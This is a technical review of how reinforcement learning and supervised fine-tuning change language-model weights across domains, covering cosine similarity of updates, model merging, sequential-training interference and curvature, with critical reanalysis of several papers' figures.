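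Weight changes can also have a near-zero cosine when both models train on the same domain. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, compared two public models that other groups had trained from this same 1.5B checkpoint with reinforcement learning on math. Their deltas were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, and so were those of two 7B math models. The paired runs differed in data and recipe, so this is not a same-data control. It still undermines the inference from perpendicular deltas to separate skills, because all four models were learning math. *ACLArena* (2026), which trained on domains in sequence, likewise found cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value between the changes that individual stages added.

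### The theorem about interference

Zhu, Jin and colleagues explain the small cosines with a theorem about gradients. They define the interference between two domains as the expected dot product of their gradients. The SFT gradient is the average score function of the given answers. For a group of G sampled answers with advantages A and score functions S, the GRPO gradient is

g = (A₁S₁ + … + A_G S_G) / G

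The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any component that all the score functions share cancels. Suppose a right answer has A = +1 and S = (10, 1), and a wrong one has A = −1 and S = (10, −1). The GRPO gradient is (0, 1), so the first coordinate cancels even though it made up nearly all of both score functions. SFT on the same two answers would give (10, 0).

Only the deviations from the group's average score function therefore affect the GRPO gradient. The theorem sets these limits for domains i and j:

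- SFT: |expected dot product| ≤ MᵢMⱼ
- GRPO: |expected dot product| ≤ VᵢVⱼ

M² is an upper limit on the average squared length of a domain's score functions, and V² is an upper limit on the average squared length of their deviations within a group. The proof also uses the facts that a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths and that the squared advantages in a group of G answers add up to G.

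The variance in this theorem is that of the score functions, not of the rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes most of the effect of their spread. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If 15 are right, they are about +0.26 and −3.87. The squares add up to 16 in both cases. But if every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group contributes no gradient, however different the answers are. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferability for General Reasoning* that this happens both when a domain has become too easy and when it is still too hard. As a run approaches either extreme, more questions contribute no gradient, and the average gradient over a batch shrinks.

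How much the cancellation removes depends on how the answers are sampled. If they come from exactly the model's own distribution, their score functions average to zero over many samples. The average of 16 then has only about a sixteenth of the typical squared length, so subtracting it makes little difference. But the reported lengths of 0.1 and 0.01 imply that the subtraction removed about 99% of the squared length. The runs sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely words, and excluded the least likely ones. Those settings may explain part of the discrepancy, in which case V is small partly because of the sampling and not only because of GRPO.

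Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested the bound by varying the temperature of the math run between 0.4 and 0.8. Higher temperatures increased V and improved the math specialist, but the merged model did best on math at about 0.65. This fits the theorem, although a higher temperature may also have changed the length or direction of the math delta.

### A small dot product at any angle

The theorem bounds the dot product only through the lengths of the vectors, so it would hold even if the gradients were parallel. For example, two identical gradients of length 0.01 have a dot product of only 0.0001 but a cosine of 1.

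The same is true of the measured deltas. Two reinforcement-learning deltas of length 0.03 would have a dot product of 0.0009 if they were parallel, while two SFT deltas of length 7.4 with a cosine of 0.1 would have a dot product of about 5.5. By this measure, reinforcement learning would interfere thousands of times less than SFT even if training on every domain produced the same change.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues give other reasons to expect perpendicular directions, including that sparse vectors in a space with very many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. That is true when the positions and signs of their nonzero entries are random, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that runs from one checkpoint tend to change the same weights.

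Another proposed reason, that the samples from two domains are independent and the deviations average to zero, doesn't explain why the updates are almost perpendicular. Independence only makes the expected dot product equal to the dot product of the two average gradients. Those averages include the advantages, so they generally aren't zero, and if they were, the model would have no consistent direction to learn in. Two independent batches of math problems also meet these conditions, but we wouldn't expect their average gradients to be perpendicular.

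An appendix bounds the cosine between two domains' gradients under additional assumptions. It assumes that every score function consists of a large component shared by all domains and a small remainder, and that remainders from different domains have cosines of at most γ. The shared component cancels, and if remainders within a group are also nearly perpendicular, the cosine between the gradients is at most about 16γ for groups of 16. The conclusion that the gradients are nearly perpendicular therefore depends on assuming that the remainders are. The paper notes that γ may not be small for every pair of domains.

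The assumption of a shared component also conflicts with the paper's measurements. If deviations from that component are a tenth of its length, score functions from different domains should have a cosine of at least 0.65. The measured cosine for reinforcement learning was about 0.001, so the domains share very little for GRPO to cancel.

### What training on one domain did to the others

The starting checkpoint's test scores were 82.0 on math, 34.9 on science, 31.0 on logic and 15.0 on code. The LoRA specialists changed these scores as follows, in percentage points.

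| Training | Math | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math RL | +3.6 | +7.6 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Science RL | +1.2 | +13.6 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Logic RL | +1.8 | +6.1 | +7.0 | +1.1 |
| Code RL | −0.4 | +3.8 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| Math SFT | +2.4 | −6.9 | −16.0 | −2.6 |
| Science SFT | −7.4 | +8.6 | −21.0 | −4.5 |
| Logic SFT | −3.6 | +1.1 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Code SFT | −2.4 | +3.5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

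Reinforcement learning added 6.8 points on the trained domain and 2.3 on the others, on average. SFT added 4.0 and cost the others 5.1.

Nearly two thirds of the transfer from reinforcement learning was on the science test, which draws on six science and medicine subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The starting checkpoint scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. As with the Qwen3-4B specialists, some of the gain may have come from finishing answers in a valid form. The transfer to logic and code was mostly within the reported margins of two to three points. Another table gives the starting checkpoint's math score as 83.1, which differs from its score in this comparison by about as much as science training changed the math score.

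In a separate experiment, a model was trained on math, science, code and logic in that order, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. Compared with the starting checkpoint, scores on the four tests fell by an average of 23.1% with SFT and rose by an average of 24.9% with reinforcement learning. These are averages of relative changes, so tests with low starting scores have a large influence. In percentage points, the average change was about 8 in either direction. Training on a mixture of the four domains raised scores by an average of 12.6% with reinforcement learning and 7.4% with SFT.

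Most of the SFT collapse came from logic, which fell from 31.0 to 9.0. Logic was the last stage, so this wasn't the usual kind of forgetting, in which new training displaces an older skill. SFT on logic alone had reached 35.0, so the earlier stages must have left the model in a state from which the logic stage couldn't recover.

### Parallel-RL

If the updates don't interfere, it should be possible to train the domains separately and add the results. Zhu, Jin and colleagues call this Parallel-RL. They tried plain averaging, a plain sum with λ = 1, TIES, and a merge that keeps only the rank-1 component of every delta. An "adapted" version starts from the sum and continues reinforcement learning on a small sample, equal to 5% of the original training set. With all 1.5 billion weights trained, the scores were:

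| Model | Math (MATH500) | Science (MMLU) | Logic | Code | Average gain on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 82.0 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 | none |
| Specialists, each on its own domain | 87.4 | 51.8 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 9.3 |
| Plain average | 85.6 | 47.3 | 39.0 | 19.0 | 6.1 |
| Plain sum | 86.4 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 |
| TIES | 87.6 | 49.2 | 43.0 | 19.7 | 8.0 |
| Rank-1 components | 87.2 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 15.9 | 6.7 |
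| Adapted sum | 88.6 | 50.9 | 49.0 | 22.5 | 10.7 |
| Domains in sequence | 87.8 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

The paper reports that the plain sum retains 94.2% of the specialists' performance. That figure includes what the starting checkpoint could already do, and the checkpoint alone scores about 77% on the same measure. The sum keeps about 71% of the specialists' gains over the checkpoint, and about half for a 7B model trained the same way. The adapted sum beats the specialists on most tests, but it has had further training, so its score can't be credited to merging alone.

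The sum of the updates points in the same direction as their average but is four times as long. If each domain had its own separate change, averaging should have lost much more than adding, but the two methods' mean gains differ by only half a point.

In the LoRA runs, the averaged model gained 11.0 points on science and 8.0 on logic, and the summed model gained 11.6 and 9.0. If gains grew in proportion to the size of the deltas, the transfer scores would predict 7.8 and 3.0 for the averaged model, and 31.1 and 12.0 for the summed one. Averaging, which applies each delta at a quarter of its strength, gave most of the benefit, and applying them at full strength added little. Scores that change this little when the deltas are scaled up might also change little when the deltas overlap somewhat, so successful addition is weak evidence that the deltas are perpendicular.

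*Audio-R1* (2026) also compared separate and joint training, on audio tasks, and reports that the joint update was more closely aligned with the single-task updates than those were with one another. This too can happen without a shared component, because the sum of four perpendicular updates of equal length has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them.

The best evidence that the changes are separate comes from leaving one delta out of the sum. In the fully trained 1.5B model, this lowered the score on the missing domain by 7.1 points on average and raised the others by 0.6. Without the math delta, the math score fell to 82.8, almost back to its starting score. Without the logic or code delta, the score on that domain fell slightly below its starting score. The results were similar for the 7B model, though its logic figures are uncertain because the same merge scores 63.0 in one table and 68.0 in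 another.

These ablations are hard to reconcile with the transfer results. Among the LoRA specialists, math, logic and code training raised the science score by 7.6, 6.1 and 3.8 points, respectively. Adding those three deltas to the base model raised it by only 3.8. If the updates didn't interfere, the combined model should have gained at least as much as the math specialist. Merging seems to preserve a delta's gains in its own domain better than its gains in other domains.

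Merging some specialists also lowers their scores in their own domains. Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a specialist on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes. Merging it with the math specialist lowered the math score by 4.0 points and the games score by 6.0, and merging it with the code specialist lowered the code score by 3.3 and the games score by 4.9. They suggest predicting such conflicts from overlap in a t-SNE plot of the score functions, a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar points together. The plot does not preserve angles, so separate clusters in it don't establish that the directions are perpendicular. Merging math and code models doesn't always work either. Wu and colleagues merged public math and code models trained from the same 1.5B checkpoint, and five existing methods lowered the score on a programming test from the code model's 36.6% to 16.5% or less.

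### Transfer without aligned updates

The theorem makes the positive transfer harder to explain. Suppose a model takes a small training step of size η on domain i, with gradient gᵢ. Yang, Liu and colleagues give the standard first-order estimate of what happens to the loss on domain j, where a lower loss is better:

new loss on j ≈ old loss on j − η(gᵢ · gⱼ)

Training on i harms j when the dot product is negative and helps when it is positive, so a bound close to zero limits helpful transfer as much as harmful interference. If the gradients stayed perpendicular throughout training, the math run should have barely improved performance on science.

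But the cosine of 0.00001 compares only the final deltas of the two runs. The math delta can help science by aligning with any direction that improves science, even if the science run took a different one. Suppose a science score rises with the sum of two weights. If the math run increases only the first weight and the science run increases only the second, their deltas are perpendicular, but both raise the score. The first-order estimate also fails over a long run, and the flat response to scaling suggests that it failed here.

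Yang, Liu and colleagues measured gradients while training Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-3B on six domains. They projected the gradients from the last four layers down to 4,096 numbers and averaged them over recent steps. The cosine similarities between domains were all small. Math and code gradients aligned weakly, and often negatively, with those from every other domain, and most weakly with each other. Gradients for questions about tables aligned positively with those for science, logic and "simulation", which involves predicting a program's inputs or outputs.

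Separate training runs gave a broadly similar ranking. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on math raised them by 5.0. So the angle seems somewhat informative about transfer, but scores could still rise when alignment was weak or negative. Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute the isolation of math and code to the amount of both in pretraining, which may mean that their updates do little except sharpen skills the model already has.

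The relative size of cosines was also informative in robot control. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained separate policies for ten related manipulation tasks and found that the pattern of alignment between updates closely resembled the pattern of transfer. It used absolute cosines, so updates in opposite directions counted as similar. The deltas of Zhu, Jin and colleagues, whose average cosine is at the chance level, don't provide a comparable ranking. A cosine near zero is compatible both with math training adding 7.6 points on science and with science training adding none on logic.

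## Domains trained one after another

The specialists compared so far all started from the same checkpoint. Developers often train a single model on several domains in turn instead, so that each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that training this way with reinforcement learning raised scores on average, but other teams have seen later stages undo earlier gains. Their experiments also show two ways to misread the cosine between two deltas. It can be high only because one delta contains the other, and an update can do damage even when it is perpendicular to the one before it.

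### Deltas that contain earlier deltas

*ACLArena* trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with about 8 billion weights, on math, search, e-commerce and instruction following, in that order. In the search stage the model looked up facts in Wikipedia, and in the e-commerce stage it handled customer requests with up to fifteen tools. Both stages began with SFT to teach the model to call tools, then continued with reinforcement learning. The math and instruction-following stages used only reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning algorithm was GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits each update at the level of whole answers rather than individual tokens.

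The team subtracted the base model's weights from the checkpoint at the end of each stage and compared the four deltas. E-commerce and instruction following had a cosine of 0.98, and search had about 0.57 with each of them. Math had 0.22 with search and about 0.08 with the other two. Each delta includes the changes from all earlier stages, so the 0.98 doesn't show that e-commerce and instruction following are almost the same skill. The changes that reinforcement learning made within each stage have the much smaller cosines mentioned earlier, at most 0.004 in absolute value.

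Two stages and two weights are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose the first stage moves the weights from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and the second moves them on to (3, 4). The second stage's own change is (0, 4), which is perpendicular to the first. Measured from the start, though, the two deltas are (3, 0) and (3, 4), with lengths 3 and 5 and a dot product of 9:

cos = 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.60

If a and b are the perpendicular changes from the two stages, the cosine between a and a + b is ‖a‖ / √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). It depends only on how far each stage moved the weights, so the example can produce almost any value:

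| Second stage's own change | Delta from the start | Cosine with the first delta |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6) | (3, 0.6) | 0.98 |
| (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.60 |
| (0, 37) | (3, 37) | 0.08 |

So the cosine of 0.98 mainly reflects how little the instruction-following stage added to a delta that was already long. The low cosines for math are also easy to misread. In the last row of the table, the first weight is still 3, so the first change is intact, and the cosine is low because the second change is much longer. *ACLArena* nevertheless describes the math direction as almost entirely rotated away by later stages.

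If the changes were all perpendicular, the cosine for math and e-commerce should also be the product of the cosines for math and search (0.22) and for search and e-commerce (0.57), which is 0.13. The measured cosine is 0.08, so some of the changes probably weren't quite perpendicular. The SFT steps are the most likely source, because the isolated comparison excludes them and their updates were typically three to seven times as long as those from reinforcement learning. Even the limit of 0.004 is about 360 times the chance level for 8 billion weights. By the formula for a shared part, that limit allows one with about 6% of a change's length.

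The same overlap complicates merging. The team averaged the four sequential checkpoints. The math change is in all four, the search change in three, the e-commerce change in two and the instruction-following change in one, so the average applies them at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% strength. The averaged model kept about 43% of the math gain, 81% of the search gain, 27% of the e-commerce gain and 74% of the instruction-following gain, each measured against the score at the end of that domain's own stage. Math lost more than half its gain even though its change was applied at full strength, so the other changes must have interfered with it.

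### What each stage did to the scores

| After training on | Math (AIME'26) | Search (Natural Questions) | E-commerce (τ³-Bench retail) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Math | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| E-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

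The e-commerce stage erased the math gain and nearly all of the search gain. Because that stage included SFT, the loss isn't clear evidence that perpendicular reinforcement-learning updates interfere. The team took answers written by the math checkpoint and measured how often each later checkpoint would choose the same next token. On AIME answers, at positions where the math checkpoint had been uncertain, agreement was 73.8% after the search SFT and fell to 67.2% after the e-commerce SFT. Neither figure changed during the reinforcement learning that followed, so most of the damage to math probably came from SFT.

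That test can miss important changes. Instruction-following training lowered the agreement by only another 0.4 points, yet it restored about 62% of the lost search score. Instruction-following training can also do harm without SFT. When the team trained the base model using only reinforcement learning on instruction following, its AIME score fell from 6.5 to 0. Wang and colleagues' instruction specialist had improved at math, but it started from a checkpoint that had already learned to write out solutions through SFT. The base model had no such training and may have learned to satisfy the constraints without working through the problem.

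### Perpendicular gradients and a fall in math

Yang, Ding and Xiong, whose work on changed neurons came up earlier, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on code, math, question answering (QA) and creative writing in sequence, with no SFT between stages. The model already wrote long reasoning before this training, and each domain had 5,120 examples. The QA questions came from a graduate-level exam collection. Math and QA rewards depended on whether the final answer was correct, code rewards on the share of tests passed, and writing rewards on another language model's judgment. After the fourth stage, they returned to math for a short "refresh".

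| After training on | Math | Code | QA | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting checkpoint) | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Math | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| QA | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Math again | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

Math scores fell by 8.8 points over the QA and writing stages, while code scores barely changed. Conflicting gradients don't seem to explain this, because the cosine between the whole-model math and QA gradients stayed close to zero in a separate run that trained on all four domains together. This evidence is limited, since it concerns gradients in joint training and not the weight changes that the sequential stages made.

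Yang, Ding and Xiong compared four specialists, each trained on one domain from the starting checkpoint. For each specialist, they picked out the 10% of neurons in every layer that had changed most. The Jaccard index between these sets averaged below 0.19 for every pair of domains. They call this weak overlap, although chance would give only about 0.05. Of the neurons that changed most in both domains of a pair, 97% were also among the most active in both. On these neurons, the math and code changes mostly pointed the same way. The math and QA changes pointed in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21, so a cosine similarity for the whole model could hide both patterns by averaging them.

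### How an update can do harm at a cosine of zero

The explanation that Yang, Ding and Xiong propose adds a second-order term to the first-order estimate used earlier. Let L be the math loss, θ the weights after math training and δ the change that QA training then makes. Expanding the loss around θ gives

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the math loss at θ, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian describes curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. If math training has converged, g is close to zero, so the first-order term g · δ is also close to zero, whatever the direction of δ. The effect on math then depends on the second-order term, which is half the squared length of δ times the curvature along δ.

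Take a network with two weights, x and y, and a math loss of

L = (x − 3)² + 10y²

At the starting point (0, 0) the loss is 9 and the gradient is (−6, 0), so gradient descent changes only x and ends at (3, 0), where the loss and the gradient are both zero. QA training then changes the weights by (0, 1), an update perpendicular to the math update and a third as long. The first-order term is zero, but the curvature along y is 20, so the second-order term is ½ × 20 × 1² = 10. The math loss therefore rises from 0 to 10, which is higher than the 9 it had before any training. If the coefficient of y² were 0.1 instead of 10, the cosine between the two updates would still be zero, but the QA update would raise the math loss by only 0.1.

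Curvature also explains why the damage need not be mutual. The harm to one domain depends on how sharply its loss curves along the other domain's update, which can differ between math and QA. When Yang, Ding and Xiong trained on QA first and math second, math reached 65.33 and QA fell only from 63.31 to 63.00. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found similar asymmetries. Training on science after math largely preserved the math score, but training on science first made math harder to learn. As with policy neighbours, a cosine cannot capture such differences.

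QA training raised the math score by 12.1 points when applied to the starting checkpoint, but lowered it by 6.6 when applied after the math stage. The expansion allows for this, because the math gradient was far from zero at the starting checkpoint and the first-order term could help. But the two QA-trained models ended up with fairly similar math scores, 55.3 and 59.9, so there may be a simpler explanation: QA training pushes the model towards one way of answering, such as shorter reasoning, which helps an untrained model and hurts a math-trained one. Comparing answer lengths before and after the QA stage would help to test this.

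### Refresh, rollback and measured curvature

A refresh could work because gradient descent corrects steep directions first. In the two-weight example, with a step size of 0.04, each step of math training multiplies the unwanted change in y by 1 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.2, so two steps leave 4% of it. If QA training had also changed a third weight, where the math loss had a curvature of 0.2, two steps would leave 98% of that change. Math performance recovers quickly, and the QA gain remains as long as it doesn't depend on y.

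The refresh results fit this account. Math returned to 66.04, and no other domain fell by more than 0.6 points. But the refresh was short only compared with the whole sequence. Yang, Ding and Xiong selected the checkpoint at step 135 of the refresh, compared with 180 steps for the original math stage, and the refresh gained 8.4 points, compared with 6.9 for the original stage. Relearning math was therefore not much faster than learning it the first time, although most of the improvement came early. A 150-step refresh on all four domains brought math back only to 63.54.

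Rolling back part of the QA update is a more direct test, since it involves no new training. Yang, Ding and Xiong ranked neurons by how active they were in both domains, how much QA training had changed them and how far that change opposed the math update. Restoring the pre-QA weights in the top 1.3% of neurons raised the math score from 59.90 to 61.25, recovering about a fifth of what was lost in the QA stage. Restoring a random 1.3% lowered the score slightly, to 59.49. Restoring a larger selection that included parts of the attention layers, 9.8% in all, recovered 57% of the loss and lowered the QA score by only 0.13 points.

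A small part of the update seems to account for much of the damage, but the reason for choosing that part is less well supported. Ranking neurons by activity alone, with the same number taken from each layer, also gave 61.25. The opposing directions may matter more for finding the right layers than the right neurons. The random comparison covers only the smaller selection, and every result comes from single training runs, so a difference of half a point could easily be noise.

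Measurements of the curvature itself give mixed support. At the math checkpoint, the math objective curved 4.5 times as sharply along the larger rollback direction as along a random direction with the same number of units per layer. At the checkpoint where the QA stage ended, the curvature along the rollback direction was negative, so the loss there lacked the simple bowl shape of the example. The exact size of the second-order damage depends on a weighted average of the curvature along the whole path between the two checkpoints, and Yang, Ding and Xiong leave that average to future work. They also acknowledge that a small gradient cosine doesn't establish that curvature dominates. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) adds a reason for caution about local measurements. It found that a curvature approximation gained little from covering more of the weights, compared with what it gained from following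 the checkpoints that training passed through.

The pattern was much weaker in a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning. QA training lowered its math score only from 48.14 to 47.56, and a 45-step refresh raised it to 48.76. The algebra shows that perpendicular updates can do serious harm, and the rollback makes it likely that a small part of the QA update did such harm in the Qwen model. It is still unknown how much of the 8.8-point fall was due to curvature.

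### Math and open-ended chat

Interference was larger when one of the domains had no checkable answers. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), Cai, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on math and general chat, either one after the other or mixed in every batch. A program checked the math answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. Some of the chat tests allow negative scores.

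| Training | Qwen math | Qwen chat | Llama math | Llama chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then math | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mixed, with whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Mixed, with modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Training on a second domain could reduce a model's performance on the first, most severely when Llama trained on chat and then math. The model could also gain less from the second domain than if it had trained on that domain alone. Qwen trained on math and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. Cai, Liang and colleagues link this to entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are. Math training tends to lower entropy and chat training tends to raise it, so a model that trains on math first explores fewer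 kinds of answer in the chat stage. They recommend starting with the domain that keeps entropy high. Training on chat first worked slightly better for Qwen but considerably worse for Llama.

In mixed training, the math and chat gradients often had negative cosines. The proposed remedy, gradient surgery, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ with

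g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and treats g₂ in the same way. With g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the new g₁ is (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to g₂. The modular version does this separately for each component of the network, so that a conflict in one layer doesn't alter the gradient everywhere else.

Surgery doesn't change perpendicular gradients, so its benefits suggest that the opposing components mattered. However, nearly all of the improvement from modular surgery was in chat. Some of it may have come from a shift in the balance between domains, since removing part of a gradient also shortens it.

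These results differ sharply from those of Zhu, Jin and colleagues. Their four domains all had checkable answers, and their model had already been through SFT on long reasoning. Cai, Liang and colleagues combined a domain that rewards one correct answer with a domain that rewards style and helpfulness, and they started from general pretrained models. Either difference could increase interference.

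But domains with checkable answers are not always compatible. In the experiment by Yang, Ding and Xiong, the QA stage that hurt math had a correct-or-incorrect reward, and the starting model was already a reasoning model. When they trained their math specialist directly on creative writing, which had a subjective reward, its math score did not drop (66.84 before, 67.16 after). The choice of domains may matter more than the type of reward. *When Domains Interact* found that puzzle training noticeably lowered math scores, while later training on science or logic mostly did not. The puzzle result fits the conflict that Zhu, Jin and colleagues saw when they merged their math and logic-game specialists.

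## Measuring what a small cosine means: two AppWorld specialists and a same-data control

To interpret a cosine of 0.06, we need to know the cosine between two unrelated runs and between two runs on the same data. McClendon measured a floor and a ceiling for a pair of specialists trained on AppWorld. In this benchmark, a model carries out everyday digital tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps, and hidden unit tests check the result.

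Both specialists come from the same domain. AppWorld tasks have difficulty levels from 1 to 3, and McClendon trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on difficulty 1 and another on difficulty 2. Tasks at both levels involve several apps, so the two copies were trained on much the same kind of work. The experiment shows how far two deltas can diverge within one domain, but it gives no direct evidence about math and code.

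McClendon trained each specialist as a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the attention and feed-forward matrices, 252 in total. The model attempted each task six times. The reward was the fraction of unit tests passed, and an attempt's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other five. He made one update per batch of attempts, at a learning rate of 0.00005, for about ten iterations. Both specialists' training rewards peaked at the fifth iteration and then fell (0.569 to 0.387 for one, 0.464 to 0.40 for the other), so he tested and merged the checkpoints from the fifth. He also trained a joint model on both difficulty levels, and it peaked at the ninth iteration.

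### The tie with joint training

| Model | Difficulty 1 (57 tasks) | Difficulty 2 (48 tasks) | All 168 tasks | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 15.8 | 2.1 | 6.6 | not given |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 31.6 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 0.379 |
| Difficulty-2 specialist | 29.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 0.523 |
| Joint training | 36.8 | 10.4 | 16.1 | 0.539 |
| TIES merge | 35.1 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 0.446 |
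| RAM+ merge | 36.8 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 0.459 |

The first three columns of scores give task-goal completion (TGC), the percentage of tasks on which every unit test passes. The total includes 63 tasks of difficulty 3, and no model solved more than one of them. RAM+ is a merging rule that treats weights changed by both specialists differently from weights changed by only one.

On the 57 difficulty-1 tasks, the difficulty-1 specialist solved 18 and the difficulty-2 specialist 17, compared with 9 for the starting checkpoint. Training on harder tasks therefore helped with easier ones almost as much as training on the easier ones did. The starting checkpoint's scores come from an outside report, so the exact gains are less certain than the similarity between the specialists. It is unclear whether training on easier tasks helped with harder ones, because the difficulty-1 specialist solved only two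 difficulty-2 tasks and the starting checkpoint solved one.

On TGC, merging tied with joint training. The joint model solved 27 tasks, the RAM+ merge 26 and the TIES merge 24. McClendon describes the tie as a failure to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that the methods are equivalent. The joint model solved 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge did not, and the merge solved 13 that the joint model did not. Of these 27 tasks, one model would have to solve at least 20 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. That is a net difference of 13 tasks, or 7.7 points, when joint training had added only 9.5 points to the starting checkpoint. Merging could therefore have lost more than half the benefit of reinforcement learning without the test detecting it. Each model also came from a single training run, so the test doesn't cover variation between seeds.

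The joint model does beat the merges on partial credit, the average fraction of unit tests passed, scoring 0.539 against 0.446 and 0.459. These differences are unlikely to come from the choice of tasks (p = 0.001 and 0.005). The difficulty-2 specialist also beat both merges on this score, although it completed fewer tasks. McClendon treats this reversal as a reason not to conclude that merging reduces capability.

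The difficulty-2 specialist completed one task fewer than the TIES merge and three fewer than the RAM+ merge, differences well within the noise. Its lead in partial credit is clearer, and training also rewarded partial credit, so the merges probably did lose something, though another seed could change that too. The merges scored close to 0.451, the average of the two specialists' scores. Only the difficulty-2 specialist outscored the merges by the paper's own figures, although the text says both specialists did.

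### Cosine, overlap and signs

McClendon reports a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10 between the two specialists' deltas. The cosine rose from 0.002 after the first iteration to 0.103 after the ninth, while the deltas grew about four times longer. It was similarly low in every type of matrix, with a maximum of 0.12 in the attention output matrices.

The highest cosines in this range come from models that had already deteriorated. The merged checkpoints came from the fifth iteration, where the cosine seems to have been 0.06 to 0.07, and most of the later rise happened while the training rewards were falling. The changes the two runs shared by then can't all have been improvements, and some may have made both models worse in the same way.

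Support overlap was about 65%. McClendon attributes this overlap to LoRA, but LoRA alone would produce an overlap close to 100%, so the 65% figure probably depends on how large a change had to be to count.

On the weights that both runs changed, the signs of the two changes agreed 51.9% of the time. McClendon calls this chance, but it is what a cosine of 0.06 should produce. If the entries of two deltas follow a joint bell curve, then

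share of matching signs = 1/2 + arcsin(cosine) / π

A cosine of 0.06 gives a sign agreement of 51.9%, and a cosine of 0.10 gives 53.2%. The sign agreement and the cosine therefore measure the same weak alignment, so the sign agreement adds no evidence that the directions are unrelated. It stays near 50% unless the cosine becomes much larger.

### Computing the cosine from the adapters

McClendon uses an identity that gives the dot product of two LoRA deltas without multiplying out their thin matrices:

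⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = ⟨B₁ᵀB₂, A₁A₂ᵀ⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The left side has two full-size deltas, with 16.8 million entries each for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The right side has two 16 by 16 tables. One holds the dot products between the columns of the two B matrices, which are the adapters' output directions, and the other holds the dot products between the rows of the two A matrices, which are their input directions. Summing over all 252 matrices gives the dot product of the whole deltas. Applying the identity to a delta and itself gives its squared length.

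With rank 1, each table has a single entry. For example, B₁ = (2, 2) and A₁ = (1, 1) give a delta with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). B₂ = (1, 3) and A₂ = (1, 0) give one with rows (1, 0) and (3, 0). Multiplying the full deltas entry by entry and adding the products gives 2 + 6 = 8. The identity gives the same result, since the dot product is 8 for the output directions (B) and 1 for the input directions (A), and 8 × 1 = 8. The cosine is likewise the output cosine, 0.89, times the input cosine, 0.71, which gives 0.63.

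So to have a high cosine, two adapters need similar input directions, which start out random, as well as similar output directions.

### What the floor and the ceiling measure

Low-rank adapters might be nearly perpendicular by construction, so McClendon measured a floor using pairs of random rank-16 adapters with the same shapes as the trained ones. Their absolute cosines were below 0.0001. Giving the random adapters the same singular values as the trained deltas made no difference (the typical absolute cosine was about 0.00002). For a ceiling, he compared one run's deltas at two checkpoints and got cosines of 0.78 to 0.81. The specialists' cosine is hundreds of times the floor and at most about an eighth of the ceiling, so he concludes that their deltas are close to perpendicular, with a small shared component that developed through learning.

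The floor rules out pure chance. The ceiling is less useful because the later delta contains the earlier one, as in the sequential experiments. If the training in between added only a perpendicular change, a cosine of 0.80 would mean the earlier delta was 80% as long as the later one. By the same calculation, the first and ninth iterations would have a cosine of about 0.25, since the delta grew fourfold. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on which checkpoints are compared.

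Two runs on the same tasks with different seeds would give a fair ceiling for the cosine. A cosine of 0.06 between difficulty levels would mean that the levels produced very different changes if two difficulty-1 runs had a cosine of 0.80, but it would be no evidence of a difference if they had a cosine of only 0.07. McClendon trained one seed per model, so we can't tell from his data which is true.

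### One set of math answers, several training methods

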